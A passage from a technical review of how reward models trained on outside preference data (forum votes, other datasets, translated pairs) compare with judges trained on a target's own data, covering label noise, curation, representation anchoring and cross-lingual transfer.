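Text judges offer a more extreme case, in which the outside data were never meant for training chatbots. Askell and colleagues (2021) proposed training a judge on votes from public forums before training it on a small set of human preference pairs. This first step, which they called preference model pretraining, reduced the number of human pairs needed. However, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) point out in *WorldPM* that the earlier team used only about 5,000 human pairs and tested the judges on data similar to their training data.

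Wang and colleagues tried forum votes on a much larger scale. For each pair of replies to the same post, they counted the one with more net votes as preferred. They trained the same model, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, on 800,000 pairs from each of three sites: the question-and-answer sites StackExchange and Quora, and the discussion site Reddit. For comparison, they included ArmoRM, a published judge with 8 billion parameters built for assistant answers.

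One of the tests uses votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two chatbots' answers. The votes are part of LMArena's *preference proxy evaluations*, a benchmark that also includes questions with verifiable answers. RewardBench, another benchmark, tests chat, reasoning and safety.

| Training data | Chatbot Arena votes | Verifiable answers | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 55.1 | 59.4 | 77.0 |
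| Quora | 60.2 | 57.7 | 69.0 |
| StackExchange | 62.8 | 62.1 | 84.4 |
| StackExchange, mathematics only | 62.9 | 62.0 | 83.3 |
| ArmoRM | 60.2 | 64.3 | 89.8 |

The StackExchange judge predicted Chatbot Arena votes 2.6 points better than ArmoRM did. Restricting it to mathematics questions made no difference, although most people use chatbots for other things. A classifier could easily tell StackExchange text from Arena text, so the distance term in the domain adaptation bound would be large, but the input shift barely hurt the judge's predictions.

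ArmoRM did not learn from Chatbot Arena votes either. Its training data were only closer to the target, so this is not quite a case of outside data beating the target's own. Wang and colleagues provide a better comparison elsewhere in the paper, where they trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on three datasets of assistant answers. The model predicted 62.1 percent of the Chatbot Arena votes when trained on 7,000 pairs from HelpSteer2, 60.9 percent with 100,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, and 65.5 percent with 800,000 pairs from RLHFlow. Training on forum data gave slightly better results than the two smaller sets, but scored 2.7 points lower than training on the same volume of assistant data.

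The authors also tested judges trained on each of the three forums and on HelpSteer2 on one another's pairs. They report that the StackExchange judge transferred best among the forum judges, so they chose StackExchange for their larger runs. Good average transfer is weaker evidence than outscoring the judge trained on the target's own data, since a judge can come second on every other dataset's test and still have the best average.

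### Were the forum labels cleaner?

The 7.7-point gap between StackExchange and Reddit on Chatbot Arena votes must come from the data, because the model and the number of pairs were the same. An obvious explanation is that StackExchange has cleaner labels because its moderation is stricter. Wang and colleagues ran two relevant tests, with mixed results.

They first grouped StackExchange pairs by the difference in votes. A reply that wins by one vote may have won by chance, but a lead of eleven or more is much less likely to be chance. If random noise were the main problem, training on the pairs with large leads should have produced a better judge. On Chatbot Arena votes, however, judges trained on differences of at least eleven votes scored 62.5 percent, while those trained on differences of one or two scored 63.1 percent. On RewardBench the large differences did help, and the scores were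 85.2 and 79.9 percent respectively.

They then used a strong existing judge with 72 billion parameters to discard pairs where it disagreed with the voters. Filtering raised the Quora judge from 60.2 to 62.2 percent on Chatbot Arena votes and from 69.0 to 85.4 percent on RewardBench. The StackExchange judge improved by less than one percentage point on both. This looks like good evidence that Quora's labels were noisier than StackExchange's.

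However, the filter may have replaced the voters' preferences with its own. A judge trained only on StackExchange pairs that the filter had rejected got about 38 percent of Chatbot Arena votes right. Training on random labels would have left it near 50 percent. The much lower score means the judge had learned a consistent preference in the opposite direction, as expected if the filter selects pairs by its own preferences. Wang and colleagues conclude that the rejected votes express real preferences and should stay in the training data. But some of those votes may be honest mistakes, since selecting every pair on which a competent judge disagrees with the voters would collect those too. Either way, a judge that improves after such filtering may have improved by imitating the filter.

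### From 800,000 pairs to 15 million

Wang and colleagues next trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million StackExchange pairs. The effect of the extra data depended on the test.

On adversarial tests, where the worse answer is well written but wrong or off topic, the loss fell steadily for every model size as the number of pairs grew. On objective tests, such as mathematics and programming problems with known solutions, the largest model improved throughout, the 7-billion-parameter model improved on some tests and got worse on others, and the smallest improved on none. On subjective tests, where the label records which answer a person or GPT-4 chose as better, more data did not improve any of the models, and the loss sometimes rose.

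The paper's main explanation is style. Early in training, the judge relied heavily on length. It was right on 82 percent of held-out forum pairs where the longer reply had won, but only 57 percent where the shorter one had. With more data it improved on the second group without getting worse on the first, so it depended less on length. Chatbot Arena voters and GPT-4 often favor longer answers with more formatting, so a judge that stops rewarding length will score lower on their labels even if it has become better at recognizing useful answers.

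To check this, Wang and colleagues added length and formatting to the judge's score as separate factors, with weights fitted to each test. The correction had a large effect for Chatbot Arena votes and GPT-4's labels, and the effect grew with training. It had little effect for HelpSteer2, whose annotators had followed detailed guidelines. After the correction, the 72-billion-parameter model beat the 7-billion one on most subjective tests, but more training pairs still didn't help. Wang and colleagues don't explain this, but they suspect that forum voters and the test annotators disagree about other things too.

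A preference shift between forum voters and chatbot users may be holding back the subjective scores, in which case more forum data wouldn't remove it. Objective tests don't have this problem, because a wrong proof is wrong for both groups. In *WorldPM 72B*, Alibaba's Qwen team suggests that judges can keep improving with scale even when the training signal is imprecise, but the team's results support this only for questions with a right answer.

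Outside data were still useful as a first stage of training. The 72-billion-parameter model was trained on each set of assistant answers, with and without earlier training on the forum data. The forum stage raised accuracy on Chatbot Arena votes by 3.3 points when followed by training on 7,000 assistant pairs, by 2.4 points with 100,000 pairs and by 0.7 points with 800,000. The benefit shrank with more of the better-matched data, as learning theory predicts.

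### Data or pretrained model?

HPSv3's wins over the older image judges may not be due only to its 1.5 million training pairs, because it also uses Qwen2-VL, a pretrained model that reads both text and images and is much larger than the older CLIP. Ma and colleagues also trained CLIP, which matches images with captions, on the same pairs.

| Judge | Pretrained model | ImageReward test | Pick-a-Pic test |
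|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 | Qwen2-VL, 7 billion parameters | 66.8 | 72.8 |
| Same data | Qwen2-VL, 2 billion parameters | 57.9 | 63.6 |
| Same data | CLIP | 62.4 | 63.9 |
| Native judge | BLIP for ImageReward, CLIP for PickScore | 65.1 | 70.5 |

Both wins disappear when the judge is built on CLIP. The CLIP version scored 3.3 points below HPS v2 on ImageReward's test, although HPS v2 also builds on CLIP and was trained on less than half as many pairs. The training settings may explain part of this, since they were the same for all the pretrained models and may have suited some better than others. But someone who saw only the finished judge would probably credit the larger dataset with an advantage that depended on the 7-billion-parameter model.

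Differences between pretrained models can also hide the advantage of a judge trained on outside data. ImageReward builds on BLIP, an image-text network, and when Xu and colleagues replaced it with CLIP, accuracy fell from 65.1 to 63.0 percent. HPS v2 would have led the CLIP version by 2.7 points, instead of the 0.6 by which it led the original. This comparison is imperfect because the two groups seem to have used different versions of CLIP. Before any preference training, one scored 54.8 percent on the test and the other 57.1.

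PickScore and HPS v2 are fairly closely matched. Both started from a large version of CLIP and trained for 4,000 steps of 128 pairs, or about 512,000 pairs each. PickScore won by 6.7 points on Pick-a-Pic, and HPS v2 won by 3.5 on its own test. The second figure is slightly inflated because Wu, Hao and colleagues chose HPS v2's training settings by their accuracy on that test. On ImageReward's test, which was outside data for both models, HPS v2 won by about 3 to 4 points. The difference probably comes from the training data, but HPS v2's data resembled ImageReward's in prompts, images and type of annotator, and we can't tell from this comparison which resemblance mattered.

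Nor does a high score mean that a judge understands the images. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, showed judges one image with two descriptions and checked whether the correct description got the higher score. HPS v2 scored exactly 50 percent on a test of where objects are in relation to each other, the same as guessing. HPSv3 did much better, at 85.9, but a related model without preference training reached 97.0. (Su and colleagues treat that model, Qwen2.5-VL, as HPSv3's starting point, while Ma and colleagues report using its predecessor, so the difference doesn't measure the damage from training exactly.)

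Su and colleagues suspect that judges learn to reward attractive images because the two pictures in a preference pair usually differ in both looks and fit to the prompt. A general preference for attractive images would transfer easily between datasets. It could also explain why a simple predictor of visual appeal scored 76.8 percent on HPS v2's test set, compared with 74.0 for ImageReward.

In cross-tests, judges trained on outside data sometimes beat those trained on the target's own data. The clearest example among images is MPS on ImageReward's test set. To find out why, researchers have to keep the pretrained model and training procedure the same and change only the data.

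## Experiments that change the data and hold the model fixed

Le and colleagues made a comparison that isn't possible with published judges. They trained a copy of one pretrained model on each of several preference datasets, using the same settings, and scored every copy on every dataset's held-out pairs. They did this for three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness, first with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and then with a Qwen model of the same size. Each native judge is fully native, because its training and test pairs come from the same collection effort.

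The helpfulness datasets differ in how they were labeled and how long their answers are. For Anthropic Helpful, people chose between two short answers. For HelpSteer3, several annotators graded each pair, and the preferred answers are about seven times as long. For UltraFeedback, GPT-4 rated the answers. The Llama judges got the following percentages of held-out pairs right.

| Trained on | HelpSteer3 test | Anthropic Helpful test | UltraFeedback test |
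|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 (18,000 pairs) | 79.3 (native) | 61.0 | 73.5 |
| Anthropic Helpful (115,000 pairs) | 67.8 | 72.6 (native) | 71.5 |
| UltraFeedback (54,000 pairs) | 71.3 | 64.7 | 77.3 (native) |

The native judge scored highest on all three test sets, by 4 to 12 points. On HelpSteer3, the Anthropic Helpful judge scored 11.6 points lower even though its dataset is more than six times larger. The Qwen judges showed the same pattern. Their smallest gap was on UltraFeedback, where the Anthropic Helpful judge scored 2.2 points below the native one.

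*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) is mainly about judges that can score unfinished answers, but it also includes a smaller experiment of the same kind. It compares ordinary judges trained separately on UltraFeedback, on an 80,000-pair collection from the company Skywork, and on HH-RLHF, which combines Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. On each test set, the native judge beat the better of the two foreign judges by 9 to 10 points. These judges saw each training pair once, while those of Le and colleagues saw each pair three times, so the native advantage doesn't seem to depend on long training.

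### Where the foreign judges won

The harmlessness results are less one-sided. Anthropic Harmless again consists of human choices. PKU-SafeRLHF pairs a safer answer with a less safe one, and RAIL rates answers on several criteria for responsible AI. Each cell gives the Llama judge's accuracy first and the Qwen judge's second.

| Trained on | Anthropic Harmless test | PKU-SafeRLHF test | RAIL test |
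|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Harmless (42,000 pairs) | 72.5 / 72.7 (native) | 92.6 / 93.2 | 90.2 / 87.5 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (27,000 pairs) | 64.9 / 64.5 | 89.3 / 88.1 (native) | 81.2 / 81.5 |
| RAIL (8,000 pairs) | 70.2 / 69.6 | 96.5 / 95.3 | 91.1 / 92.0 (native) |

On PKU-SafeRLHF, both foreign judges beat the native one with both pretrained models. The largest lead is 7.3 points, and the standard error on this test set is under one point, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Dataset size doesn't explain the result either, because the RAIL judge won by the most and had the smallest dataset.

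The native judge probably does worse because its training labels contain more errors than the test labels, or because it learned too much of their noise in three passes over them. Few of the test labels can be random mistakes, since a judge that has never seen PKU-SafeRLHF agrees with 96.5 percent of them. To test the training labels, the researchers kept PKU-SafeRLHF's texts, relabeled half of the training data with AI models, and trained a Llama judge on that half. With one labeling method, in which a large model writes out reasons based on general principles and a smaller one picks the label, the judge scored 93.9 percent on the original test, compared with 89.3 percent for the judge trained on the dataset's own labels. The prompts and answers therefore aren't the problem, but this experiment can't separate the two candidate explanations.

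Transfer also depended on direction. RAIL's judge did very well on PKU-SafeRLHF, while PKU-SafeRLHF's judge trailed by about 10 points on RAIL. A symmetric measure of distance between datasets could not have predicted this difference, a limitation Hanneke and Kpotufe pointed out in their theoretical work.

The native judge leads by an average of 5.2 points over all 24 comparisons. Its average lead is 8.4 points for helpfulness but only 2.0 for harmlessness, mostly because of its four losses on PKU-SafeRLHF. The matrix measures the size of the native advantage, but it can't identify the cause because the datasets differ in several ways at once. That requires experiments that vary volume, noise or representation separately.

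### Volume

In 2024, Shen and colleagues trained preference models on increasingly large portions of four datasets, using models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters, which are small and old by current standards. More data improved performance on held-out pairs from the same dataset. On RewardBench, a benchmark separate from all four, it often made no difference and sometimes made performance worse. The choice of dataset mattered more. UltraFeedback was best for chat at every model size, HH-RLHF for reasoning and SafeRLHF for safety. In one comparison, 10,000 pairs from SafeRLHF did better than 140,000 from HH-RLHF.

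SafeRLHF is the same dataset as PKU-SafeRLHF, whose judges did poorly on other harmlessness data in the matrix above. Its pairs suit RewardBench's safety questions, which are about whether a model should refuse, much better than they suit Anthropic's annotators. So one can't rank datasets as good or bad in general.

Larger models give similar results. *HelpSteer3-Preference* compares judges built on the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model but trained on different datasets, using two benchmarks that come from none of those datasets. The judge trained on Skywork's 80,000 pairs scored 73.6 percent on RM-Bench, where many wrong answers differ from the right one by a few words. The judge trained on the roughly 7,000 pairs of HelpSteer2-Preference, an earlier dataset from the same company as HelpSteer3, scored 77.3 percent. On JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge can tell correct from incorrect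 answers to difficult questions, the judge trained on the smaller dataset scored 3.7 points higher.

Foreign data can thus do worse than the target's own data with ten times as many pairs, or better with a tenth as many. These experiments don't contradict the theory that volume can make up for a mismatch, but they do suggest that a modern pretrained model learns most of what a dataset can teach it from the first ten thousand or so pairs, and that the error left after that comes from the mismatch.

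### Random noise

Shen and colleagues also flipped training labels at random. With 30 percent flipped, their judges kept between 79 and 95 percent of their best accuracy on held-out pairs. They describe the datasets as extremely noise invariant.

That is too generous at the lower end. Guessing gets 50 percent, so a judge that starts at 70 percent and keeps 95 percent of that still has 66.5, but one that keeps 79 percent has about 55. It has lost three quarters of its advantage over a coin. (The 79 percent came from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 judge trained on HH-RLHF, where even newer judges get only about 72 percent of pairs right.)

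Most of the 16 combinations of model and dataset still held up well, because random flips shrink a majority without reversing it. At this flip rate, a pair that splits people 90 to 10 produces labels that split 66 to 34, and a 60 to 40 pair produces 54 to 46. A judge trained on such labels becomes less confident but still ranks the same answer higher, so its pairwise accuracy hardly changes. Reversals happen because limited data makes the judge's estimates slightly wrong, and an error of a few points is now enough to reverse the 60 to 40 pair but not the 90 to 10 pair.

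Shen and colleagues' judges behaved this way. As the flip rate rose, their predicted probabilities gathered around 0.5, but accuracy dropped sharply only after 30 to 40 percent of the labels had been flipped. For UltraFeedback, the judge trained on clean labels was overconfident, and training on noisy labels reduced the calibration error, the gap between how confident a judge is and how often it is right, from 0.183 to 0.086.

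The size of the loss is also about what the noise discount predicts. At a flip rate of 30 percent, 1,000 labels carry about as much information as 160 clean ones, which is like halving the dataset 2.6 times. Shen and colleagues found that each doubling of SafeRLHF raised accuracy by 2.4 to 4.7 percent, depending on the model. Halving it 2.6 times should therefore lower accuracy by about 6 to 12 percent, and the measured losses for SafeRLHF were 6 to 15 percent. Random noise does little harm because it acts like a reduction in dataset size, which has little effect on accuracy.

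If so, random noise can explain few of the foreign wins between datasets of this size. A native dataset would need a very high flip rate, or very few pairs, for its judge to fall 5 points behind.

Patterned errors, such as always picking the longer answer, don't lower a judge's confidence in this way. If the longer answer is worse in 30 percent of pairs, there are as many wrong labels as in the flipping experiment, but the judge gets those pairs wrong with full confidence. An experiment with random flips can't detect this, and real annotators' mistakes are probably more patterned than random.

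It is also hard to tell how much noise a real dataset contains. When Shen and colleagues flipped some of the labels, the predictions of judges trained on HH-RLHF collapsed towards 0.5 sooner than those of judges trained on other datasets, and they suspect that the HH-RLHF labels were noisier to begin with. But they also found that the two answers in an HH-RLHF pair tend to be much more alike than those in an UltraFeedback pair. People may be split on those pairs, in which case a prediction near 0.5 would be correct.

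### Curation against volume

If patterned errors matter more than random ones, correcting labels should help more than adding pairs. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested this on public preference pairs from more than 40 sources. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs to a small seed dataset did not improve the judge trained on it, but adding curated pairs improved it steadily. With about 290,000 curated pairs, a judge with 8 billion parameters had a higher average score across six benchmarks than the best earlier open judge, which had 70 billion.

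To test which part of the curation was responsible for the result, the researchers had the same annotators label three comparable sets of pairs under different conditions, then trained a judge on each set.

| Labeling condition | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| Seed judge, no new labels | 71.0 |
| Annotators see only the conversation and two answers | 71.4 |
| They also see AI-written notes on what a good answer needs | 72.1 |
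| They also follow a full protocol, with search engines and AI assistants | 74.2 |

Before relabeling, judges trained on the three sets already differed by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain from the first condition may not be real. The usual way of collecting preferences, reading two answers and picking one, therefore added little or nothing to this judge. It gained 3.2 points when annotators had to look up facts and have code run before deciding. In a related test, labels from AI models alone added only 0.1 points.

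This is the best evidence so far that cleaner labels can make a model trained on outside data win, since all of the training data came from outside the benchmarks. But many of the benchmark questions have a right answer, so a search engine helps with them much more than it would help in deciding which of two poems people like.

The later, automatic stage of curation also used a judge trained on the annotators' labels, and discarded many of the pairs where the judge's prediction differed from the original label. Like the filter in the WorldPM experiments, this removes both mistakes and labels that reflect different tastes. Liu and colleagues then put discarded pairs back with the labels reversed, and the average over seven benchmarks rose from 85.8 to 88.6 percent. Reversing a label helps if the original annotator got a fact wrong, but if the annotator just preferred something else, it trains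 the judge to prefer the opposite of what that person wanted. These benchmarks would not measure that loss.

Carefully made labels can also lower a judge's score when they reflect qualities the benchmark doesn't measure. For HelpSteer3's code pairs, NVIDIA recruited annotators with software engineering experience and asked them to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness. A judge trained only on these pairs scored 65.5 percent on RM-Bench's code questions, while one trained only on science and mathematics pairs scored 68.5. On JudgeBench's coding questions, the scores were 54.8 and 66.7, though that part has only 42 pairs. *HelpSteer3-Preference* attributes this to the benchmarks, which count only whether the code works. The code judge's training data matched the benchmarks in subject but not in preference, and the difference in preference outweighed the benefit of the shared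 subject.

### Protecting the representation

Le and colleagues also used a method they call representation anchoring to try to prevent the damage to pretrained representations that Hong and colleagues blame for native judges' losses across languages.

The method keeps a frozen copy of the pretrained model during training. For each answer, it compares the internal vectors of the judge's last layer with those of the frozen copy, token by token, and adds the difference to the loss:

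total loss = preference loss + λ × average squared distance from the original vectors

The number λ sets how strongly the judge is held back. After training, the developer discards the frozen copy.

Le and colleagues tested anchoring in weak-to-strong training, a stand-in for a future in which people can no longer evaluate AI outputs reliably. A small judge learns from half of a dataset's labels and then labels the other half, and a larger model learns from those imperfect labels. For a Llama judge trained this way on HelpSteer3, anchoring raised accuracy from 54.4 to 61.2 percent on Anthropic Helpful, from 68.7 to 71.8 percent on UltraFeedback, and from 75.7 to 77.6 percent on HelpSteer3 itself. Cruder ways of limiting how far training moves the model, such as stopping early, produced part of these gains.

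Averaged over all 24 cross-dataset tests, foreign judges trained on weak labels without anchoring fell 6.4 points short of native judges trained on original labels. Anchoring reduced the shortfall to 5.5 points, while foreign judges trained on original labels fell short by 5.2. Anchoring therefore recovered most of the loss caused by weak labels but did little to close the gap between foreign and native judges. Anchoring was tested only on judges trained on weak labels, so it might still help foreign judges trained on original labels close some of that gap.

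Anchoring sometimes lowered accuracy. For Qwen trained on HelpSteer3 and tested on Anthropic Helpful, accuracy fell from 59.4 to 56.8 percent, and changing the strength or the layer did not reverse the drop. The judge trained on HelpSteer3's original labels scored only 58.4 percent on the same test, compared with 71.3 percent for the native judge. HelpSteer3's annotators and Anthropic's seem to want different answers, which a better representation can't fix.

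The strength of the anchor mattered too. In the Llama experiments on HelpSteer3, the judge that stayed closest to the original model was not the best. It kept its general features but learned too little about which of those features people care about.

### Aligning two datasets without target labels

DIAL, Wu and Choudhury's method, directly addresses input shift by making source and target texts hard to tell apart in the judge's representation. A network called the critic assigns a number to each text and learns to make the average for source texts differ as much as possible from the average for target texts. Training then adjusts the language model's vectors to shrink that difference.

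Wu and Choudhury compared DIAL with a plain foreign judge and with a native judge trained on target labels that DIAL doesn't use. The native judge, which they call an oracle, shows how much there was to gain. All three used a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters. The table averages the tests within each setting, and the last column gives the share of the gap between the foreign and native judges that DIAL closed.

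| Source and target | Foreign judge | DIAL | Native judge | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English forum posts; the same forums in Korean, Thai and Chinese | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.66 | all |
| Forum posts rewritten in formal English; the original posts | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 59% |
| Ten labeled safety pairs; the rest of the same dataset | 0.84 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 49% |
| Fragments of student arguments; whole essays | 0.516 | 0.577 | 0.857 | 18% |

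The figures are accuracies, except in the last row, where they are correlations with human grades.

Across languages, DIAL matched the native judge without any target labels. In several of the nine individual tests it scored a point higher, which is within the margin of error for 1,000 test pairs. Conditions were close to ideal for a foreign judge, because Wu and Choudhury made the Korean, Thai and Chinese data by machine-translating English posts and keeping the English readers' votes. The preferences on both sides were therefore the same by construction, and the whole gap came from input shift. The formal posts were also rewritten from the same forums. Only the essay test had a target with its own graders and its own task, and there DIAL closed less than a fifth of the gap.

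DIAL can also align the wrong things. In a toy task, the judge must pick the odd one out from five foods. If every source example has four fruits and a vegetable, the judge may learn to pick whatever is not a fruit. Wu and Choudhury point out that if every target example has four vegetables and a fruit, DIAL could match fruits with vegetables and keep the rule "not a fruit", which is wrong every time. In their own tests with more varied foods, DIAL did learn to pick the odd one out, while foreign judges trained without DIAL often did no better than chance. But the critic has no labels that show which alignment is correct.

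### How much of the native advantage is real?

Some of the native judge's lead may come from learning how the dataset was made, although this report has so far attributed it to knowing what people prefer. Training and test pairs usually come from the same chatbots, annotators and recruitment drive, and a judge can learn patterns from all of these that would be useless on other datasets.

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, looked for such regularities in two datasets of conversations rated by the users themselves. They trained a small judge on 25 different subsets of each dataset, with every pair included in 20 subsets and left out of 5. They measured memorization as the probability the judge gives to the user's actual choice when it has trained on the pair, minus the probability when it hasn't. For example, if the judge gives the choice 0.90 when it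 has trained on the pair and 0.55 when it hasn't, the memorization score is 0.35. They then checked which features of a pair predicted this score.

In PRISM, where the answers come from 21 different chatbots, the identity of the chatbot was among the strongest predictors. The judges had learned to recognize the style of the chatbots that people usually preferred. When a favored chatbot lost, they judged the pair correctly if it was in their training data, because they had memorized the exception, and often failed if it wasn't. In the second dataset, Community, all answers to a prompt come from one model, so the judges could not use this shortcut. They did much worse on unseen pairs from users with at most a secondary education. Nearly all of those users had joined in a second wave of recruitment. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference between them and the other users in English proficiency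 or in the topics they discussed, and conclude that the judges had memorized a coincidental pattern in how users were recruited.

The chatbot finding is the more convincing of the two. Less educated users may want different answers, and a judge trained mostly on other people would then fail on them for a reason unrelated to recruitment. Verhoeven and colleagues acknowledge that their results are associations and don't establish what causes the memorization.

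Still, a shortcut based on chatbot style would inflate the native scores in a matrix like that of Le and colleagues. HelpSteer3's answers come from 17 models, and if the same models appear in its training and test pairs, a native judge scores higher for having learned which models tend to win. That would not help the cooking company in Seoul, because all the drafts it wants to compare come from a single assistant. Verhoeven and colleagues recommend holding out whole groups of users, or all answers from certain models, and testing on those. If a native judge still led on answers from held-out models, its lead would not depend on having learned which models tend to win.

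The choice of labeler can also affect the result. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) compares its own judge, trained on human labels, with one from Skywork whose training data included labels by GPT-4. On RewardBench's hard chat questions, the two scored within 2.2 points of each other where people had supplied the labels, but the Skywork judge led by 11 to 19 points where GPT-4 had. The judges use different pretrained models, but that can hardly explain a gap that appears only when the labeler changes. GPT-4 had labeled part of the Skywork judge's training data as well as part of the test, and anyone who saw only the combined score would have thought the Skywork judge was better at judging chat.

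Artefacts can also favor the foreign judge, if they lower its rival's score. HelpSteer3 trained one judge on about 32,000 English pairs and another on about 8,000 pairs in 13 other languages. On RM-Bench, which is in English, the foreign-language judge scored 82.4 percent and the English judge 79.9. When the right and wrong answers were both short, the foreign-language judge scored 84.7 and the English judge 84.6. When the wrong answer was longer than the right one, their scores fell to 78.3 and 59.8. In the benchmark's easiest category, where length and formatting favor the right answer, the English judge was ahead by 5.6 points. The foreign-language judge won overall because it had a weaker bias toward long answers, which lowers scores on this benchmark, and not because it was better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

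## Judges trained in one language and tested in another

A good translation of a preference dataset changes only its language, so Hong and colleagues used translation to compare judges across languages. They collected about 108,000 preference pairs from five English datasets, set aside a fifth, and machine-translated the remaining 86,000 into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. They trained a Llama model and a Qwen model, both with 3 billion parameters, on each of the five versions. For the tests, they translated RewardBench into the same four languages.

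On every translated test, the English judge had a higher average than the judge trained in the test's own language. The table gives its lead in percentage points, first for Llama and then for Qwen.

| Test language | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | +7.2 / +2.0 | +2.0 / −0.2 | +1.3 / +3.5 | +6.9 / +5.4 | +4.3 / +2.6 |
| Italian | +7.6 / +6.1 | +6.8 / +0.4 | +0.2 / +2.7 | +9.4 / +3.2 | +6.0 / +3.2 |
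| Korean | +0.2 / +2.3 | +0.6 / −1.6 | +3.4 / +4.5 | +12.9 / +12.2 | +4.3 / +4.3 |
| Chinese | −14.0 / −11.1 | +4.1 / +3.1 | +1.4 / +2.5 | +26.7 / +16.9 | +4.6 / +2.8 |

The English judges' lead varies widely by task. Nearly three quarters of it comes from reasoning, which here means mathematics and programming problems, while in ordinary chat it averages zero. Their largest lead and largest deficit are both in Chinese. The English Llama judge got 79.3 percent of the Chinese reasoning pairs right, and the Chinese judge got 52.6, barely better than guessing. On Chinese chat, the English judge got 54.7 percent and the Chinese judge 68.7. A company with a Korean cooking assistant would care mostly about chat, and on Korean chat the English judge led by 0.2 points with one model and 2.3 with the other.

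The lead also nearly vanished when Hong and colleagues repeated the experiment with a larger model, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen. The English judge's average lead ranged from −0.9 to +1.1 points, which is too small to mean much on a test of about 3,000 pairs. The Spanish judge averaged 77.0 percent over the four translated tests, against 76.0 for the English one, which fits poorly with the paper's description of English as the lingua franca of reward modeling.

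The researchers also tested whether English judges train better chatbots. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote four answers to each of 10,000 translated prompts, a judge picked the best and the worst, and the model trained on those pairs with DPO. GPT-4o then compared the trained model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. English judges gave better results than target-language judges in Spanish, Italian and Korean. The two tied in Chinese, which is better than one would expect given that the English judge trails by 11 to 14 points on Chinese chat. The largest improvement over the starting model was 9.3 points of win rate, in Spanish.

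### Nobody asked a Korean speaker

The native judges share only a language with the target, because the pairs they were trained on were translated and kept their original labels. More than half of those labels came from ArmoRM, a published judge also used in the forum experiments. The test pairs are also translations, and GPT-4o graded the chatbots.

The experiment therefore measures how well a judge applies one fixed set of preferences to Korean text. It can't show whether Korean readers share those preferences, because the design rules out any preference shift between the languages. This is a much narrower finding than "English data predict Korean preferences better than Korean data do", which is how a reader might easily take it. (The next section turns to Wu and colleagues, who did use local ratings.)

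Only one of the five tests, the original English RewardBench, needed no translation. The English judge was the native one on this test, and with Llama it scored 90.0 percent, while the other four judges scored between 79.0 and 81.0. Even with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, where the leads on the other tests had disappeared, it was 2.4 points ahead of the next best judge.

### The collapse explanation

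Hong and colleagues think the English judges win because English training disturbs the pretrained representation least. To measure the disturbance, they took passages that exist in parallel translations, fed each passage to a judge in all five languages, and recorded the vector from the last layer each time. This gives five vectors per passage. They stacked the five into a matrix and computed its singular values, σ₁ to σ₅, which measure how far the vectors extend along each of five perpendicular directions, starting with the largest. Their measure of collapse is the share of the first:

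collapse = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + σ₃ + σ₄ + σ₅)

The share is 1 if the five vectors point the same way, and 0.2 if they are equally long and all perpendicular to each other. For equally long vectors in between, a cosine of 0.5 between every pair gives 0.38, and a cosine of 0.9 gives 0.63.

The English judges stayed closest to the original model on this measure, and the Korean judges moved furthest towards 1. Both effects were stronger in Llama than in Qwen, and Llama's target-language judges also trailed by more on average. The researchers infer from this that a judge keeps its general abilities when training leaves its representation unchanged, and loses some of them when training makes its representations of different languages more alike.

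A second step in the argument is that the original representation is worth keeping. The evidence is the length of the token embeddings, the vectors a model stores for each token in its vocabulary. In two models pretrained mainly on English, English token embeddings had clearly different lengths from Korean or Chinese ones. In the Llama and Qwen models, the lengths were similar across languages, which suggests that pretraining had covered all of them reasonably well.

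All of this evidence is correlational and comes from five training languages and two small models. No experiment changed the amount of collapse while holding the training data fixed. The obvious test would be to train on the Korean pairs while anchoring the representation, as Le and colleagues did for other datasets, and see whether the Korean judge catches up.

The measure also can't distinguish a model that has lost information about language from one that has become better at recognizing shared meaning. The five vectors all represent the same passage, so either change would move the measure towards 1. DIAL deliberately moves the representations of English and Korean texts closer together, and it raised accuracy on the Korean texts.

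### Bad translations could do the same

Only the English judge was trained on text that had not been machine-translated. Machine translation tends to do more damage in Korean than in Spanish, and it can easily ruin mathematics and code, where one altered symbol makes a right answer wrong. Damaged training pairs would explain why English had its largest lead in reasoning, and why the Spanish and Italian judges beat the Korean judge on the Korean test with both 3-billion-parameter models. But the collapse explanation also predicts the Korean test result, since Korean training moved the representation most, so that result doesn't show which explanation is right.

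A comparison with another translation of the same benchmark suggests that damage was common. Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024), in *M-RewardBench*, translated RewardBench into 23 languages with Google Translate, then had people check the results and removed prompts that contained several errors or didn't make sense outside English. Two of the best judges they tested, both of the scoring kind, lost 4.7 and 6.6 points in reasoning compared with the English original. On the translations by Hong and colleagues, ArmoRM lost between 19 and 24 points in reasoning. These are different judges, which may explain some of the difference, but it's hard to see why ArmoRM alone would be so much worse at translated mathematics. If the target-language training pairs were in a similar state, the English judge had a large advantage unrelated to the language itself.

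The Chinese Llama judge's scores point the same way. It got 86.6 percent of the reasoning pairs right in English, a language in which it had seen no preference pairs, and 52.6 percent in Chinese. So Chinese training had not destroyed its ability to judge a proof or a program. General damage to the representation should have hurt it in both languages, whereas garbled Chinese training pairs would hurt it mainly in Chinese. (One could reply that the distortion is worst in the language of training. The published measure doesn't separate the languages, so it can't settle this.)

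Translated text may also explain the one category where the English judge did badly. On Chinese chat, the 7-billion-parameter English judge scored 55.0 percent and the Chinese judge 67.9, but the Korean judge scored 73.5 without having trained on any Chinese pairs. The Spanish and Italian judges also beat the Chinese one. The three judges' advantage may simply have come from getting used to the odd phrasing of machine translation, since it didn't come from knowing what Chinese readers like.

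### What a judge reads from the representation

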